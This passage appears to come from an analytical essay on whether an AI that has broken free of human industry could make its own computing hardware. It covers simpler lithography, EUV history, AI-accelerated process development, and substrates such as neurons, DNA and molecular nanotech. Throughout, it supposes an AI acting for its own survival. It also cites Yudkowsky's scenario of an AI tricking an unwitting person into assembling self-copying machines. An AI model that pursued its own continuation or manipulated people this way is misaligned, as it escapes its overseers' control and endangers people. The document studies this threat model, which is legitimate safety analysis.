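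### Stamps and X-rays

Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned plate, called a template, into soft resist. It needs no light source, and Canon, which sells the machines, reports a resolution of 15 nm or better. LaPedus says that the main weakness is overlay, or how accurately each layer lines up with the one below, and that chipmakers use the method mostly for niche products. Dust is also a problem because the template touches the resist, and a particle trapped between them can damage the template.

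Nanoimprint would solve much of the electron beam's speed problem for an AI. A slow beam could write one template over several days, and the template could then print the same pattern thousands of times. But a template has to carry the pattern at its final size, while the pattern on a DUV or EUV mask is four times larger. The beam therefore has to be more accurate, and every defect in the template is printed at full size.

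Recent progress has mostly been company announcements. In August 2025 the Chinese company Prinano said it had delivered a nanoimprint machine that prints lines finer than 10 nm. In December 2025 the Japanese company DNP announced a nanoimprint template with 10 nm lines. Making a processor also requires accurately aligning dozens of layers, and neither company announced a working processor.

X-ray lithography is an older idea. X-rays with a wavelength of around 1 nm can print very fine patterns, but lenses and mirrors don't focus them well. IBM and several Japanese companies spent years, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, on a version that shines X-rays through a full-sized mask held a few micrometres above the wafer. The mask had to be a membrane thin enough to let X-rays through, and tiny distortions in it shifted the pattern. The best X-ray sources were particle accelerators, which are hardly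 simpler than the lasers they would have replaced. Chipmakers gave up the method as DUV improved.

The American start-up Substrate revived the idea in October 2025, when it said it had printed 12 nm features using X-rays from a compact accelerator. These were test patterns, and Substrate was raising money at the time. It hopes to be making chips in 2028.

### What every route still needs

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) calls semiconductor manufacturing the most precise manufacturing process that exists. An AI that accepted larger features could relax some of that precision, but it would still need, for example, very pure silicon. A transistor's behaviour depends on adding as little as one atom of boron or phosphorus for every 50 million atoms of silicon, and stray impurities have to be much rarer than that. This is about as true of a chip from 1990 as of one made today.

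| Input | Why a simple factory still needs it | What would make it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Pure silicon | Impurities change how transistors switch | Existing wafers, cut into small pieces or polished and used again |
| Gases and acids | Every film, etch and cleaning step uses them | Nitrogen, oxygen and argon come from air; small output needs little of the rest |
| Resist | All forms of lithography here need a layer that records the pattern | Simple plastics that work with electron beams |
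| Vacuum equipment | Deposition, etching, ion implantation and electron beams all use it | Smaller chambers and salvaged pumps |
| Metrology (measuring equipment) | Engineers can't correct errors they can't see | Electron microscopes, which can also write patterns |

A small line could make a stock of standard 300 mm wafers last much longer by cutting them up. Each has the same area as 576 Minimal Fab wafers, so a stock of 10,000 would yield several million small wafers, even after waste.

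An AI could also avoid the short shelf life of modern photoresists by using PMMA, the plastic in acrylic glass. PMMA is easy to make and records extremely fine patterns from an electron beam, but it typically needs a dose of several hundred microcoulombs per square centimetre, at least ten times the dose assumed above. A wafer layer that took three hours at 1 microampere would then take more than a day, and the AI would need ten times as many machines for the same output.

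The substitutes for measuring equipment are less obvious. A fab needs separate instruments to measure the thickness of films a few nanometres deep, the position of each layer and the amount of each added element. An AI could inherit these instruments from existing fabs and universities, but it would need to keep them calibrated and eventually copy them.

Nobody has published a complete design for a minimal chip industry, with every material and instrument traced back to ordinary rock, air and metal. Fab2's plan covers the tools inside a fab but leaves the silicon, gases and resists to outside suppliers.

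## Whether superhuman AI could speed up chip process development

Several of the simpler ways of making chips, such as fast electron-beam machines and Fab2's miniature factories, still need years of work, so an AI that chose one would have to finish developing it itself. Process development means finding a sequence of steps, and settings for every machine, that produces working chips at an acceptable yield. An AI far cleverer than human engineers might do the thinking in hours, but it would still have to run wafers through machines and examine the results, so the time it saved would depend on how much of the work is thinking.

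### Where the years go

Chipmakers used to introduce a new node about every two years. By 2022 the interval had stretched to two and a half or three years, according to DigiTimes. TechInsights' *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait* dates TSMC's first 3 nm production chips to three years after its first 5 nm ones. Companies work on several nodes at once, so a single idea takes longer than the interval between nodes to reach customers. Researchers at Berkeley made fin-shaped transistors in the late 1990s, and Intel put them into volume production in 2011. In 2017, IBM and its partners presented the stacked-sheet transistor used in the 2 nm generation, eight years before TSMC produced one in volume.

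The table breaks the work down by type. Its wafer and mask times come from Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, which appeared before EUV entered production, and van Gerven's *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (2025). The other entries are rough industry norms.

| Kind of work | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Thinking: choosing designs, guessing at causes, planning tests | Hours to months |
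| Waiting for wafers to go through the fab | About 40 days at 28 nm, 120 days at 2 nm |
| Waiting for a new mask | 7 to 13 days |
| Measuring | Hours for a microscope image, six weeks for a standard test of how chips age |
| Building tools | Months to modify a machine, years to create a new type |
| Raising yield after the first working chips | Often a year or more |

Fabs take 1 to 1.5 days on average for each layer they print with a mask, and the best take 0.8. A 7 nm chip made without EUV has 80 to 85 such layers, so it spends nearly three months in the fab. At 120 days per pass, engineers at a 2 nm fab get only three chances a year to correct faults that show up in finished chips.

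For much of that time the wafers are waiting for a machine. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where wafers arrive at random and processing times also vary at random, the average time a wafer spends at a machine is

*T* / (1 − *u*),

where *T* is the average processing time and *u* is the share of time the machine is busy. At 90 per cent busy, a wafer spends ten times as long there as its processing takes, compared with twice as long at 50 per cent. Real fabs schedule their wafers better than this, but they still accept long queues because idle machines cost money.

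Raising yield takes time partly because some faults are rare. If a fault spoils one wafer in a thousand, a fab has to process about 3,000 wafers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. An AI that needed only a few hundred wafers could ignore such a fault.

### The 33 years behind EUV

EUV lithography shows how the different kinds of delay combine. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT presented the first EUV images in 1986. They had a resolution of only 4 micrometres, but by 1990 a group at AT&T had printed 50 nm features (Naulleau 2019, in *EUV Lithography*). Although this showed that the light could print very fine patterns, volume production didn't begin until 2019.

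For the first decade, the main obstacle to EUV lithography was doubt. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history written for ASML, describes the scepticism that Kinoshita and his American counterparts met from audiences. ASML started its own programme in 1997, and in 2001 it gave a small group modest resources to build a prototype. It shipped two prototypes in 2006, a pre-production machine in 2010 and the first production machine in 2013. Jos Benschop, whom ASML hired to start the programme, had predicted volume production in 2006 and later admitted that it came 13 years late.

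Most of the later delay came from the light source. A wafer needs a fixed dose of light, so a weak source slows the machine. The 2006 prototype took more than 21 hours to expose one wafer, according to *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moores Law*. ASML needed about 250 watts to reach 125 wafers an hour. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited* reports an unstable 30-watt source in 2007 and the first demonstration of a way to reach 250 watts in 2014. In April of that year, Nanowerk (2014) reported that the sources in actual machines produced only 10 to 15 watts, after industry and governments had spent $15 billion to $20 billion on EUV. A test machine at TSMC had just broken down.

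Better insight might have shortened some of this. One of the main gains came from hitting each tin droplet twice, and a physicist with an excellent plasma simulation might have worked out the best timing and droplet shape much earlier. Other problems appeared only in working hardware. For example, tin splashes onto the mirror that collects the light, and engineers had to run the source for long periods to learn how fast the mirror degraded and whether a remedy lasted.

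The other parts of EUV needed different amounts of thinking and building:

- **Mirrors.** Benschop says the optics had always looked like the biggest challenge, but Zeiss solved the problem early. By 2013 the mirrors reflected close to the theoretical maximum of about 70 per cent, according to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab*. The theory of these mirrors was already well understood, so most of the work was learning to polish, coat and measure them.
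- **Masks.** An EUV mask is itself a layered mirror, and a flaw buried in the layers can appear on every chip. Making masks with few enough flaws required new inspection equipment. Lasertec launched its machine for inspecting finished masks with EUV light only in 2019.
- **Resists.** A good resist has to react to little light, hold a fine pattern and leave smooth edges, and improving one of these usually harms another. Chemists can't calculate the result reliably, so they have to make and test many compounds.

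Benschop says chipmakers still needed one or two nodes to learn to use the machines after the first ones arrived, because they had to adjust the scanner, masks, resists and design software to one another.

Much of the work on EUV went into speed. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EUV Is So Difficult*, the lithography expert Chris Mack says that anything is possible, but asks whether EUV is possible at a worthwhile cost. If output rises in proportion to source power, a 10-watt machine exposes about five wafers an hour, so it could make the 1,500 exposures in the earlier example in less than two weeks. The weak sources of 2014 would therefore have been strong enough for an AI with modest needs, if the machines ran reliably and the masks and resists were good enough.

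### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. The formula named after him also applies to a research programme:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, *s* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is the speed-up of the whole. Suppose engineers spend 60 per cent of a ten-year programme thinking, and an AI makes that part instant. Then *p*/*s* falls to zero, *S* is 1/0.4 = 2.5, and the programme takes four years. If the AI thought only ten times as fast as people, the programme would take 4.6 years, about seven months longer.

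The share of time spent on thinking matters much more. If it were 30 per cent, making thinking instant would leave seven years of development, and if it were 90 per cent, one year. The 60 per cent figure is an illustration, since no chipmaker seems to have published a breakdown for a real node. The share is also hard to define, because engineers think about one experiment while they wait for another.

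The formula treats the other 40 per cent as fixed, but chipmakers already have several ways to shrink it. One is the short loop, a test in which wafers go through only the steps under study. At one day per layer, a three-layer loop takes three days, while a full 80-layer chip takes 80. In *Innovations in design of backend interconnect short loop test chips*, Thakurta (2024) describes test chips that let engineers develop the wiring without waiting for the transistors below it. *Yield learning and process optimization on 65-nm CMOS technology* reports that engineers extended the method to parts of the transistor itself and found defects faster. Short loops miss problems that arise between distant steps, such as heat from a later step spoiling an earlier layer, so engineers still need some full passes.

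Full passes can be faster too. Rapidus claims that it can cut the usual 120 days to 50, and to 15 for urgent wafers, though it has yet to show these times in mass production. Its machines process wafers one at a time, while in an ordinary fab wafers travel in lots of 25 and each has to wait for the other 24 at every step. An AI without customers could also shorten the queues by leaving its machines idle half the time. ASML's Michael Lercel told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab with very low utilisation can run at the raw processing time.

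Running experiments in parallel saves limited time because no test can be designed using the results of others run at the same time. This applies, for example, when a fab gives each of the 25 wafers in a lot a different setting. An AI with a hundred etching machines could map a process broadly in a day, but would then need further rounds to find the best settings.

Simulation can replace some of the wafers used in development. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, says the traditional cycle of building and testing is too slow and expensive for the most advanced processes. It recommends virtual fabrication, in which software builds a model of the chip step by step so that engineers can find problems before using silicon.

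The next table applies assumed speed-ups to a made-up breakdown of the ten years. The fourfold speed-up for wafers is half of what Rapidus claims for urgent wafers.

| Kind of work | Years now | Assumed speed-up | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 6.0 | Instant | 0 |
| Waiting for wafers and masks | 1.6 | 4 times | 0.4 |
| Measuring | 0.4 | 2 times | 0.2 |
| Building tools | 1.4 | 2 times | 0.7 |
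| Raising yield | 0.6 | 2 times | 0.3 |
| Total | 10.0 | About 6 times | 1.6 |

Building tools becomes the largest remaining part of the development time. It is also the hardest to shorten, because a new machine needs parts from suppliers who have to build machines of their own. If a programme depended on a technology as new as EUV was in 2001, building tools would take far more than 1.4 years.

Faster process development would matter considerably to an AI with a fixed stock of chips that fail at 9 per cent a year. It would have 39 per cent of them left after ten years, 69 per cent after four and 86 per cent after 1.6. But an AI trying only to survive would probably copy a known process, for which engineers have already done much of the thinking. Superhuman thinking could then remove a smaller share of the development time, and most of the work would be building, testing and correcting.

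Better thinking could also reduce the number of experiments needed, which Amdahl's law doesn't account for. An engineer who correctly guesses the cause of a fault the first time needs one wafer run instead of, say, five. The main uncertainty is how large this reduction could be, and the best evidence comes from a competition between engineers and software.

### Engineers against algorithms

Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues set up the competition at Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines, and described it in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023). Players had to find settings for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide, using a simulator instead of real wafers. In the game, each recipe they tried cost $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000. A recipe chosen at random had a 0.003 per cent chance of meeting the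 target.

Six process engineers with doctorates played. The best reached the target for $105,000, and the senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress. The researchers also tested three versions of Bayesian optimisation, a method in which a program builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. The algorithms started with no knowledge of etching, and only 13 of their 300 attempts reached the target for less than the best engineer spent. One attempt that the researchers allowed to continue cost $739,000.

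The best result came when the expert did the early exploration and narrowed the range of settings, and the best algorithm then finished the job, for a median total cost of $52,000. The algorithm lacked guidance if the expert handed over too early, and the expert had already spent money on slow fine-tuning if the handover came too late.

The costs also allow a rough estimate of how long each approach would take. If the winning engineer ran the average batch of four recipes each round, $105,000 paid for 21 rounds. The algorithm's $739,000 paid for an opening batch of 32 recipes and about 350 rounds of one recipe each. At one round a day, the engineer would have finished in three weeks and the algorithm in about a year.

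The result is now mostly of historical interest, because the algorithms knew nothing about plasma or chemistry and a modern language model has read a great deal about both. The gap between senior and junior engineers suggests that such knowledge replaces experiments. Kanarik and colleagues expected that building knowledge into the algorithms would let the algorithms take over earlier, but argued that engineers would always need new data close to the target, where many settings interact in ways that no earlier model predicts well. A superhuman AI might need far fewer than 21 rounds, but probably more than one.

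### What AI has sped up so far

Recent projects have given AI systems the knowledge that Lam's algorithms lacked. *VPEvolve* (2026) uses a language model to write recipes for computational lithography, which adjusts the shapes on a mask to compensate for blurring when they are projected onto the wafer. The model had process manuals, tools for analysing the layout, and ten runs of commercial software per case. The test cases derive from an academic model of a 45 nm process, so the work involved no wafers. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026) tests similar agents on atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one atomic layer at a time, but it uses a model of the reactor instead of a real one.

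Experiments on real machines have been narrower. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) tested a program that sets up an industrial laser to cut finished wafers into dies, a job that often takes an expert two to four weeks for a new product. The program adjusted 11 settings while a technician operated the machine and took measurements. On wafers carrying real products, it found a process that cut 34 per cent faster than the expert's and left the dies equally strong. This is a gain in production speed, not development time. Several members of the team work for ASMPT, whose laser unit they used.

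Automated laboratories can also produce knowledge that people can use. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes simple rules extracted from an automated search for the best way to grow films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor for power electronics. A person who followed the rules by hand, changing one of four settings at a time, nearly matched the machine's best film after 58 runs. An AI could pass such rules on to robots at other sites, but growing one film in one machine is a much smaller problem than making a chip with a thousand steps.

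The largest speed-ups are in simulation. NVIDIA's *Advancing Semiconductor Innovation Across Materials Engineering and Manufacturing* reports that Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, uses NVIDIA software that cut one calculation of material behaviour from five days on 64 processor cores to about two hours on one GPU. IT之家's *英伟达称 AI 重塑芯片工厂* reports that a model at Lam Research predicts plasma behaviour in milliseconds, while a full simulation can take days. Both figures come from NVIDIA, which sells the hardware. The IT之家 article adds that important process changes still need detailed simulation, real experiments and an engineer's approval.

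Amdahl's law limits such gains. If chemistry simulations took up a twentieth of a ten-year programme, making them 50 times faster would shorten it by just under six months. Faster simulations would save more time if engineers ran thousands of them in place of wafer tests, as Applied Materials intends.

The only figure here from actual chip production comes from TSMC, and it is modest. IT-Online's *TSMC uses Nvidia for design and manufacture* (2026) reports that running computational lithography on GPUs instead of ordinary processors improved cost effectiveness or cycle time by 20 to 50 per cent. TSMC also uses machine learning to keep thousands of process steps on target, classify defects and schedule wafers, but the article gives no figures for how much this helped.

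AI has made more visible progress in chip design, which comes before fabrication. OpenAI says its first accelerator, Jalapeño, took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when designers send the finished design for manufacture, and partly credits its own models. SemiAnalysis counts about 16 months from hiring the first team, and also credits a large budget and practical design choices. Compared with the usual 18 months, the saving is nine months by OpenAI's count and about two by SemiAnalysis's.

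In November 2026 OpenAI described similar work with the chip designer AMD. OpenAI's models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14 per cent on circuits for AMD's next flagship GPU. OpenAI says this equalled a year of ordinary progress in under five months, but OpenAI chose that comparison itself, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that OpenAI did not disclose which models AMD's engineers used.

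| Work | Where the result came from | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lam's etching game | Simulator | Half the cost, with an expert's help |
| Laser dicing | Industrial machine, real wafers | 34% faster cutting |
| Materials calculation at Applied Materials | Simulation | About 55 times faster |
| Computational lithography at TSMC | Computing for production | 20–50% better cost or cycle time |
| Jalapeño | Finished chip | 9 or 16 months to tape-out |
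| AMD's GPU circuits | Design software | Up to 14% better circuits |

These results suggest that AI will shorten parts of the path from a new process to volume production, but none shows that it has shortened the whole path. Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, calls it credible that development cycles could fall to a third of their present length. In project reviews, Chen sees that teams can now often contain within days design problems that once took weeks. Chen thinks the deeper reason is that changes in the equipment and methods for experiments and validation let some teams replace slow, expensive hardware work with smaller, cheaper tests that they repeat more often. Chen offers no measurements. Yield work could certainly be made faster outside the fab. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Complete End-To-End Closed-Loop Product Yield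 Ramp And Learning*, the search for a fault often passes between several teams that hand over data manually, and an AI that did all their jobs would not need the handovers.

### Whether faster chip development would speed up AI

Forethought expects advances in physical technology to speed up AI progress, because rapid industrial growth would supply more energy and compute for running and improving AI systems. It expects this feedback loop to start later and run more slowly than the one in which AI improves its own software. By its estimates, the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, while the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. It also says that progress in some technologies may not speed up until industry has expanded, because researchers will lack the physical equipment for experiments.

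Chip technology might respond unusually well to extra effort. Forethought cites estimates that most industries must double production between one and ten times to halve costs. For transistors, whose long-running fall in cost is known as Moore's law, it puts the figure at a fifth of a doubling, or about 15 per cent more production. Forethought calls this an outlier, and nobody knows whether such rapid learning would continue near the physical limits of silicon.

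More factories would probably add more compute than faster development. Suppose AI shortened the gap between nodes from three years to one, and each node cut energy use by the 30 per cent that TSMC promises for 2 nm. After three years, the newest chips would do about twice as much work per joule as they would have at the old pace. In that time, the world's stock of AI compute would grow almost eighteenfold if it kept multiplying by 2.6 each year. Faster development would matter most once power or factory space limited the growth of compute.

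Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly AI systems far more intelligent than the best people could discover radically new technology. Cotra can imagine such systems directing laboratory work that leads to very small, partly biological machines before robots have taken over ordinary industry. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent systems would probably find something, but thinks it could take decades.

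## Computing hardware that needs no chip factory

Even with simpler fabs and faster process development, an AI would still depend on silicon. Some writers think a capable enough AI could grow its computers from living cells, or have molecules build them. It would then need no quartz mines or lithography machines.

### The argument from brains and cells

Byrnes argued on LessWrong that, since brains exist, it must be possible to grow brain-like computers that assemble themselves. He imagined robots growing them in vats from plants and oxygen. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, runs on roughly 20 watts, and grows from food.

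Cannell (2023) estimates in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that a brain performs between 10^23 and 10^25 operations in its first 30 years, or about a billion seconds. That is 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second. An H100 chip performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts. By these figures, a brain running on about 20 watts performs 2 to 180 times as many operations per joule, though researchers disagree about what counts as an operation in a brain.

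In *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky described a molecular route. In his scenario, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins from them, then gets an unwitting person to mix the proteins. These form a microscopic factory, which builds tougher machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a very capable AI could do, and expects such an AI to find something better.

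Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this route is physically possible in "Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis," from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Algae are already solar-powered factories a few micrometres wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes can build almost any protein from genetic instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers could go further, because evolution can only make small changes that are useful at every step and because it builds mostly with proteins. The forces that hold proteins in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond.

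Their main source is *Nanosystems* (1992), in which the engineer Eric Drexler analysed machines that position individual atoms. One of his designs is a computer made of sliding diamond rods, and he calculated that molecular factories could double in number every hour. With enough raw materials, a single factory with the mass of a bacterium, about a picogram, would become more than a tonne of factories after 60 doublings, or two and a half days. Building the first factory would therefore take almost all the time.

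In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that AI systems might eventually run inside bacteria-like machines that replicate within hours. In a discussion with Lee about what evidence would change their forecasts, she called this a second branch towards self-sufficiency, separate from humanoid robots, and said it was hard to argue that its probability was very low. She would watch robot hands and production figures, but these provide little evidence about this branch, so slow progress in robotics would be only partly reassuring.

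### How far a possible machine is from a working one

The brain shows that physics allows a certain kind of computer, but not how many experiments an engineer would need to make one. Lee pointed out that people can build aircraft but are nowhere near building an artificial bird that can land on a branch and fly as efficiently as a real one. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite aircraft, which carry ten thousand times the load of the strongest birds. Both points are fair, because engineers often beat nature at one task long before they can copy everything else it does. A self-sufficient AI would need growth and self-repair as well as speed.

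One of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples supports Lee. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the world's books would fit in a speck of dust at 100 atoms per bit, and noted that DNA already used about 50 atoms per bit. Engineers have since spent more than 60 years shrinking memory, with enormous commercial rewards for success. By the figures in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Feynman's speck would still hold data about 6,000 times more densely than a two-terabyte memory card.

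Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that an early superhuman AI could build Drexler's machines, because they think the problem mostly requires thinking, though they accept that it might not be able to. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI could also redesign the experiments. For instance, instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, it might order one bacterium that makes them all. They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early after its methods improved. But its scientists already knew how to read DNA and needed to do it faster and more cheaply, whereas nobody has yet built a molecular factory.

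In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the computational physicist titotal (2023) doubts that theory could replace much of the laboratory work. Exact quantum calculations are feasible only for tiny systems, and good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. An AI would have to rely on human laboratories, which work at human speed, or build an automated one, which would probably take more than a few years.

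The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the relevant question was whether a million cooperating superintelligences could solve the problem in a few years. He and titotal both put the chance that some material would allow self-copying machines more impressive than ordinary life at about 95 per cent, but they disagree about the timing. Kokotajlo gives a 50 per cent chance that people will see some very powerful kind of nanofactory, while titotal thinks even a million superintelligences would probably not solve the problem in a few years. Both call their numbers guesses.

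Kokotajlo suggests spreading one's uncertainty over many orders of magnitude. If the task needs between 10^4 and 10^16 laboratory tests, with each power of ten equally likely, an AI that could run 10^8 tests would have a (8 − 4)/12, or 33 per cent, chance of success. With a thousand times as many tests, its chance would be 58 per cent. This range is invented, and no one has evidence for a real one, which is why Cotra finds the probability so hard to bound.

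### Light, analogue circuits and new semiconductors

The alternatives closest to practical use change how a chip computes but not much about how companies make it. Optical processors encode numbers in light and multiply them by passing the light through tiny adjustable components. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter reported an optical processor that ran the language model BERT at nearly the accuracy of ordinary hardware. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, roughly a fifteenth of an H100's speed and a little over half its energy efficiency. Light did the multiplication, but electronics controlled it and stored the data, so the processor still contained about 50 billion transistors, nearly as many as an Ampere GPU.

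Analogue processors compute with physical quantities such as voltage and current. In a common design, each parameter is the conductance of a memory cell. A voltage across the cell produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, and currents on a shared wire add up, so the circuit multiplies and adds without moving the parameters out of memory. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built an optical version from tiny lights and a camera sensor. They projected that the approach could be about 100 times as energy-efficient as leading GPUs, but their machine held only 256 parameters, while the model assumed earlier uses 250 billion for every token.

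Other groups still build transistors but replace the silicon with other materials. In 2024 a team at Peking University made a small AI processor from 3,000 carbon-nanotube transistors. In 2025 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai built a 32-bit processor from molybdenum disulphide, a semiconductor a few atoms thick. It had 5,900 transistors, about 57 million times fewer than Rubin, and ran at kilohertz speeds. Its developers said that about 70 per cent of the manufacturing steps could use existing silicon production lines, which would help a chip company but do little for an AI without access to those lines.

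Printed electronics come closest to working without a fab. A printer lays down conducting and semiconducting inks, and in 2025 engineers at Duke University printed nanotube transistors with channels less than a micrometre long. But if each transistor and its wiring filled a square 100 micrometres on a side, matching Rubin's transistor count would take about 3,400 square metres. At a kilohertz, the circuit would also run about a million times more slowly than Rubin, so matching Rubin's speed would take around 3,400 square kilometres, more than the area of Luxembourg. Printing could still be useful for sensors and simple controls.

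### Neurons and DNA

Cortical Labs, an Australian company, grows human neurons on a chip covered with electrodes. Each neuron fires when its inputs push its voltage past a threshold. The electrodes stimulate the cells and record their firing, and software turns the pattern of firing into an action. In 2022 the company's researchers reported that about 800,000 neurons had improved at the video game Pong. In early 2026 a developer used about 200,000 neurons on the company's equipment to play the shooting game Doom. They played better than random but far worse than a person. Ordinary software translated between the game and the cells, so it is hard to tell how much of the skill came from the neurons.

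The company's CL1 computer, which went on sale in 2025 for about $35,000, has 59 electrodes and keeps its cells alive for up to six months. A rack of 30 uses 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 30 watts per machine. At 800,000 neurons per machine, matching the number in a brain would take about 107,000 machines, which would cost nearly $4 billion and draw around 3 megawatts. Most of that power keeps the cells alive and runs the electronics, so the brain's 20 watts is a poor guide to how much power such a computer would use.

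Some laboratories grow neurons into small balls called organoids. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out access to organoids of about 10,000 neurons, which live for around 100 days. Organoids have no blood vessels, so oxygen reaches only a fraction of a millimetre into the tissue and the middle of a larger ball dies. An AI would have to grow a circulatory system as well to keep a much larger organoid alive.

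Computing with neurons still requires a fab, but not an advanced one. A room-sized production line could make electrodes tens of micrometres wide, so an AI that had made neurons useful for computing could support them with simple chips.

DNA computing needs even less. A strand of DNA can push another strand out of a double helix if it fits better, and the released strand can set off the next reaction. The concentrations of the strands represent numbers. In 2025 Kevin Cherry and Lulu Qian at the California Institute of Technology showed that a DNA network in a test tube could learn to classify 100-bit patterns from examples. Such reactions take minutes to hours, and if each layer took an hour, a 100-layer language model would need more than four days to produce one token. DNA is much better for storing a model than for running one. A two-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would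 fit in about 4 nanograms of DNA.

### Building atom by atom

Atomically precise manufacturing would put each atom where the designer wanted it, and could produce ordinary circuits as well as Drexler's rods. According to titotal, a collaboration led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle began trying to develop it in the early 2000s and hoped to sell nanofactories by 2030. They started with the small task of placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface with a molecular tool.

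The calculations showed that the carbon pair bonds readily to the surface, but pulling the tool away takes about 5 electronvolts of energy, and the pair is more likely to come away with the tool than to stay on the surface. In one set of simulations, a tool with germanium tips failed four times out of five, and one with silicon tips failed every time. A later paper claimed that the germanium tool always worked, which titotal finds unlikely.

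Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham led the only experimental team. After ten months it had a few images of the diamond surface, too blurred to show whether an atom had landed in the right place. The team switched to silicon and used mechanical force to flip pairs of atoms back and forth. In 2025 a group at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported a more reliable method, in which molecules fixed to silicon pull single hydrogen atoms off a microscope's probe. A useful machine would need millions of such operations in three dimensions. In 2023 titotal guessed that a nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, a forecast that assumes no great help from AI.

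| Candidate | Recent result | Distance from running a current AI model | Parts of the chip chain it still uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical processors | 65.5 trillion operations a second | Runs small models; about 1/15 of an H100 | Nearly all, including memory |
| Analogue optical computer | 256 parameters | About a billion times too few parameters | Lights, sensors, converters, memory |
| Nanotubes and thin semiconductors | 5,900 transistors | 57 million times fewer than Rubin | Most fab steps, though not EUV |
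| Printed electronics | Single transistors under 1 micrometre | Thousands of square kilometres per Rubin | Purified inks, printer controls |
| Living neurons | Doom with 200,000 neurons | Cannot run one; about 430,000 times fewer neurons than a brain | Electrodes, amplifiers, an ordinary computer |
| DNA | Learned 100-bit patterns | Days per token, if it could hold the model | Machines that make and read DNA |
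| Atomic manufacturing | Moved single hydrogen atoms | No working computer part | Microscopes and their electronics |

Only the optical processor can run an existing language model, and it depends on almost the whole chip supply chain. DNA and atomic manufacturing could in principle do without that chain, because cells copy DNA without machines and a nanofactory would copy itself, but they are the furthest from doing useful computation. Printed electronics already work and need little from a fab, but they are far too slow.

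These results reflect what human laboratories have tried with modest budgets. A superhuman AI might do better, but it would have to make most of the discoveries itself.

### Why a trained model can't simply move

Even a working brain-like computer would not be ready to run the AI that built it. A trained model is a file of numbers and a program that combines them. Engineers can move it from an NVIDIA GPU to a Google chip by rewriting some of the software, because both chips do digital arithmetic and produce nearly the same results.

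Running a model on analogue hardware is harder because each parameter becomes a physical property that varies from device to device and drifts over time. Engineers often have to adjust the model for a particular chip, though Lightmatter avoided retraining by surrounding the optical part with digital electronics. In a dish of neurons, the parameters correspond to the strengths of billions of connections, which nobody can set individually.

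An AI would instead have to teach the new hardware by distillation, which Cannell notes requires only the inputs and outputs of the original model. This could be very slow, though. He estimates that humans think at about 10 tokens a second. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take nearly 48,000 years at that rate. People learn from far fewer tokens, about 10 billion by Cannell's estimate, but that still takes some 30 years.

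With digital chips, an AI needs to do that training only once, because it can copy the file to every other chip. Brain-like computers might each have to learn separately. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called this "mortal computation", since the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies. The cells in today's versions live for six months, so such a computer would die long before it finished training. An AI might find faster cells or a way to copy connections, but it would need its existing chips to keep working until then.

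Distillation also copies behaviour imperfectly. A student model that matches its teacher's answers in training may act differently in new situations, so a misaligned AI couldn't be sure that its successors shared its goals.
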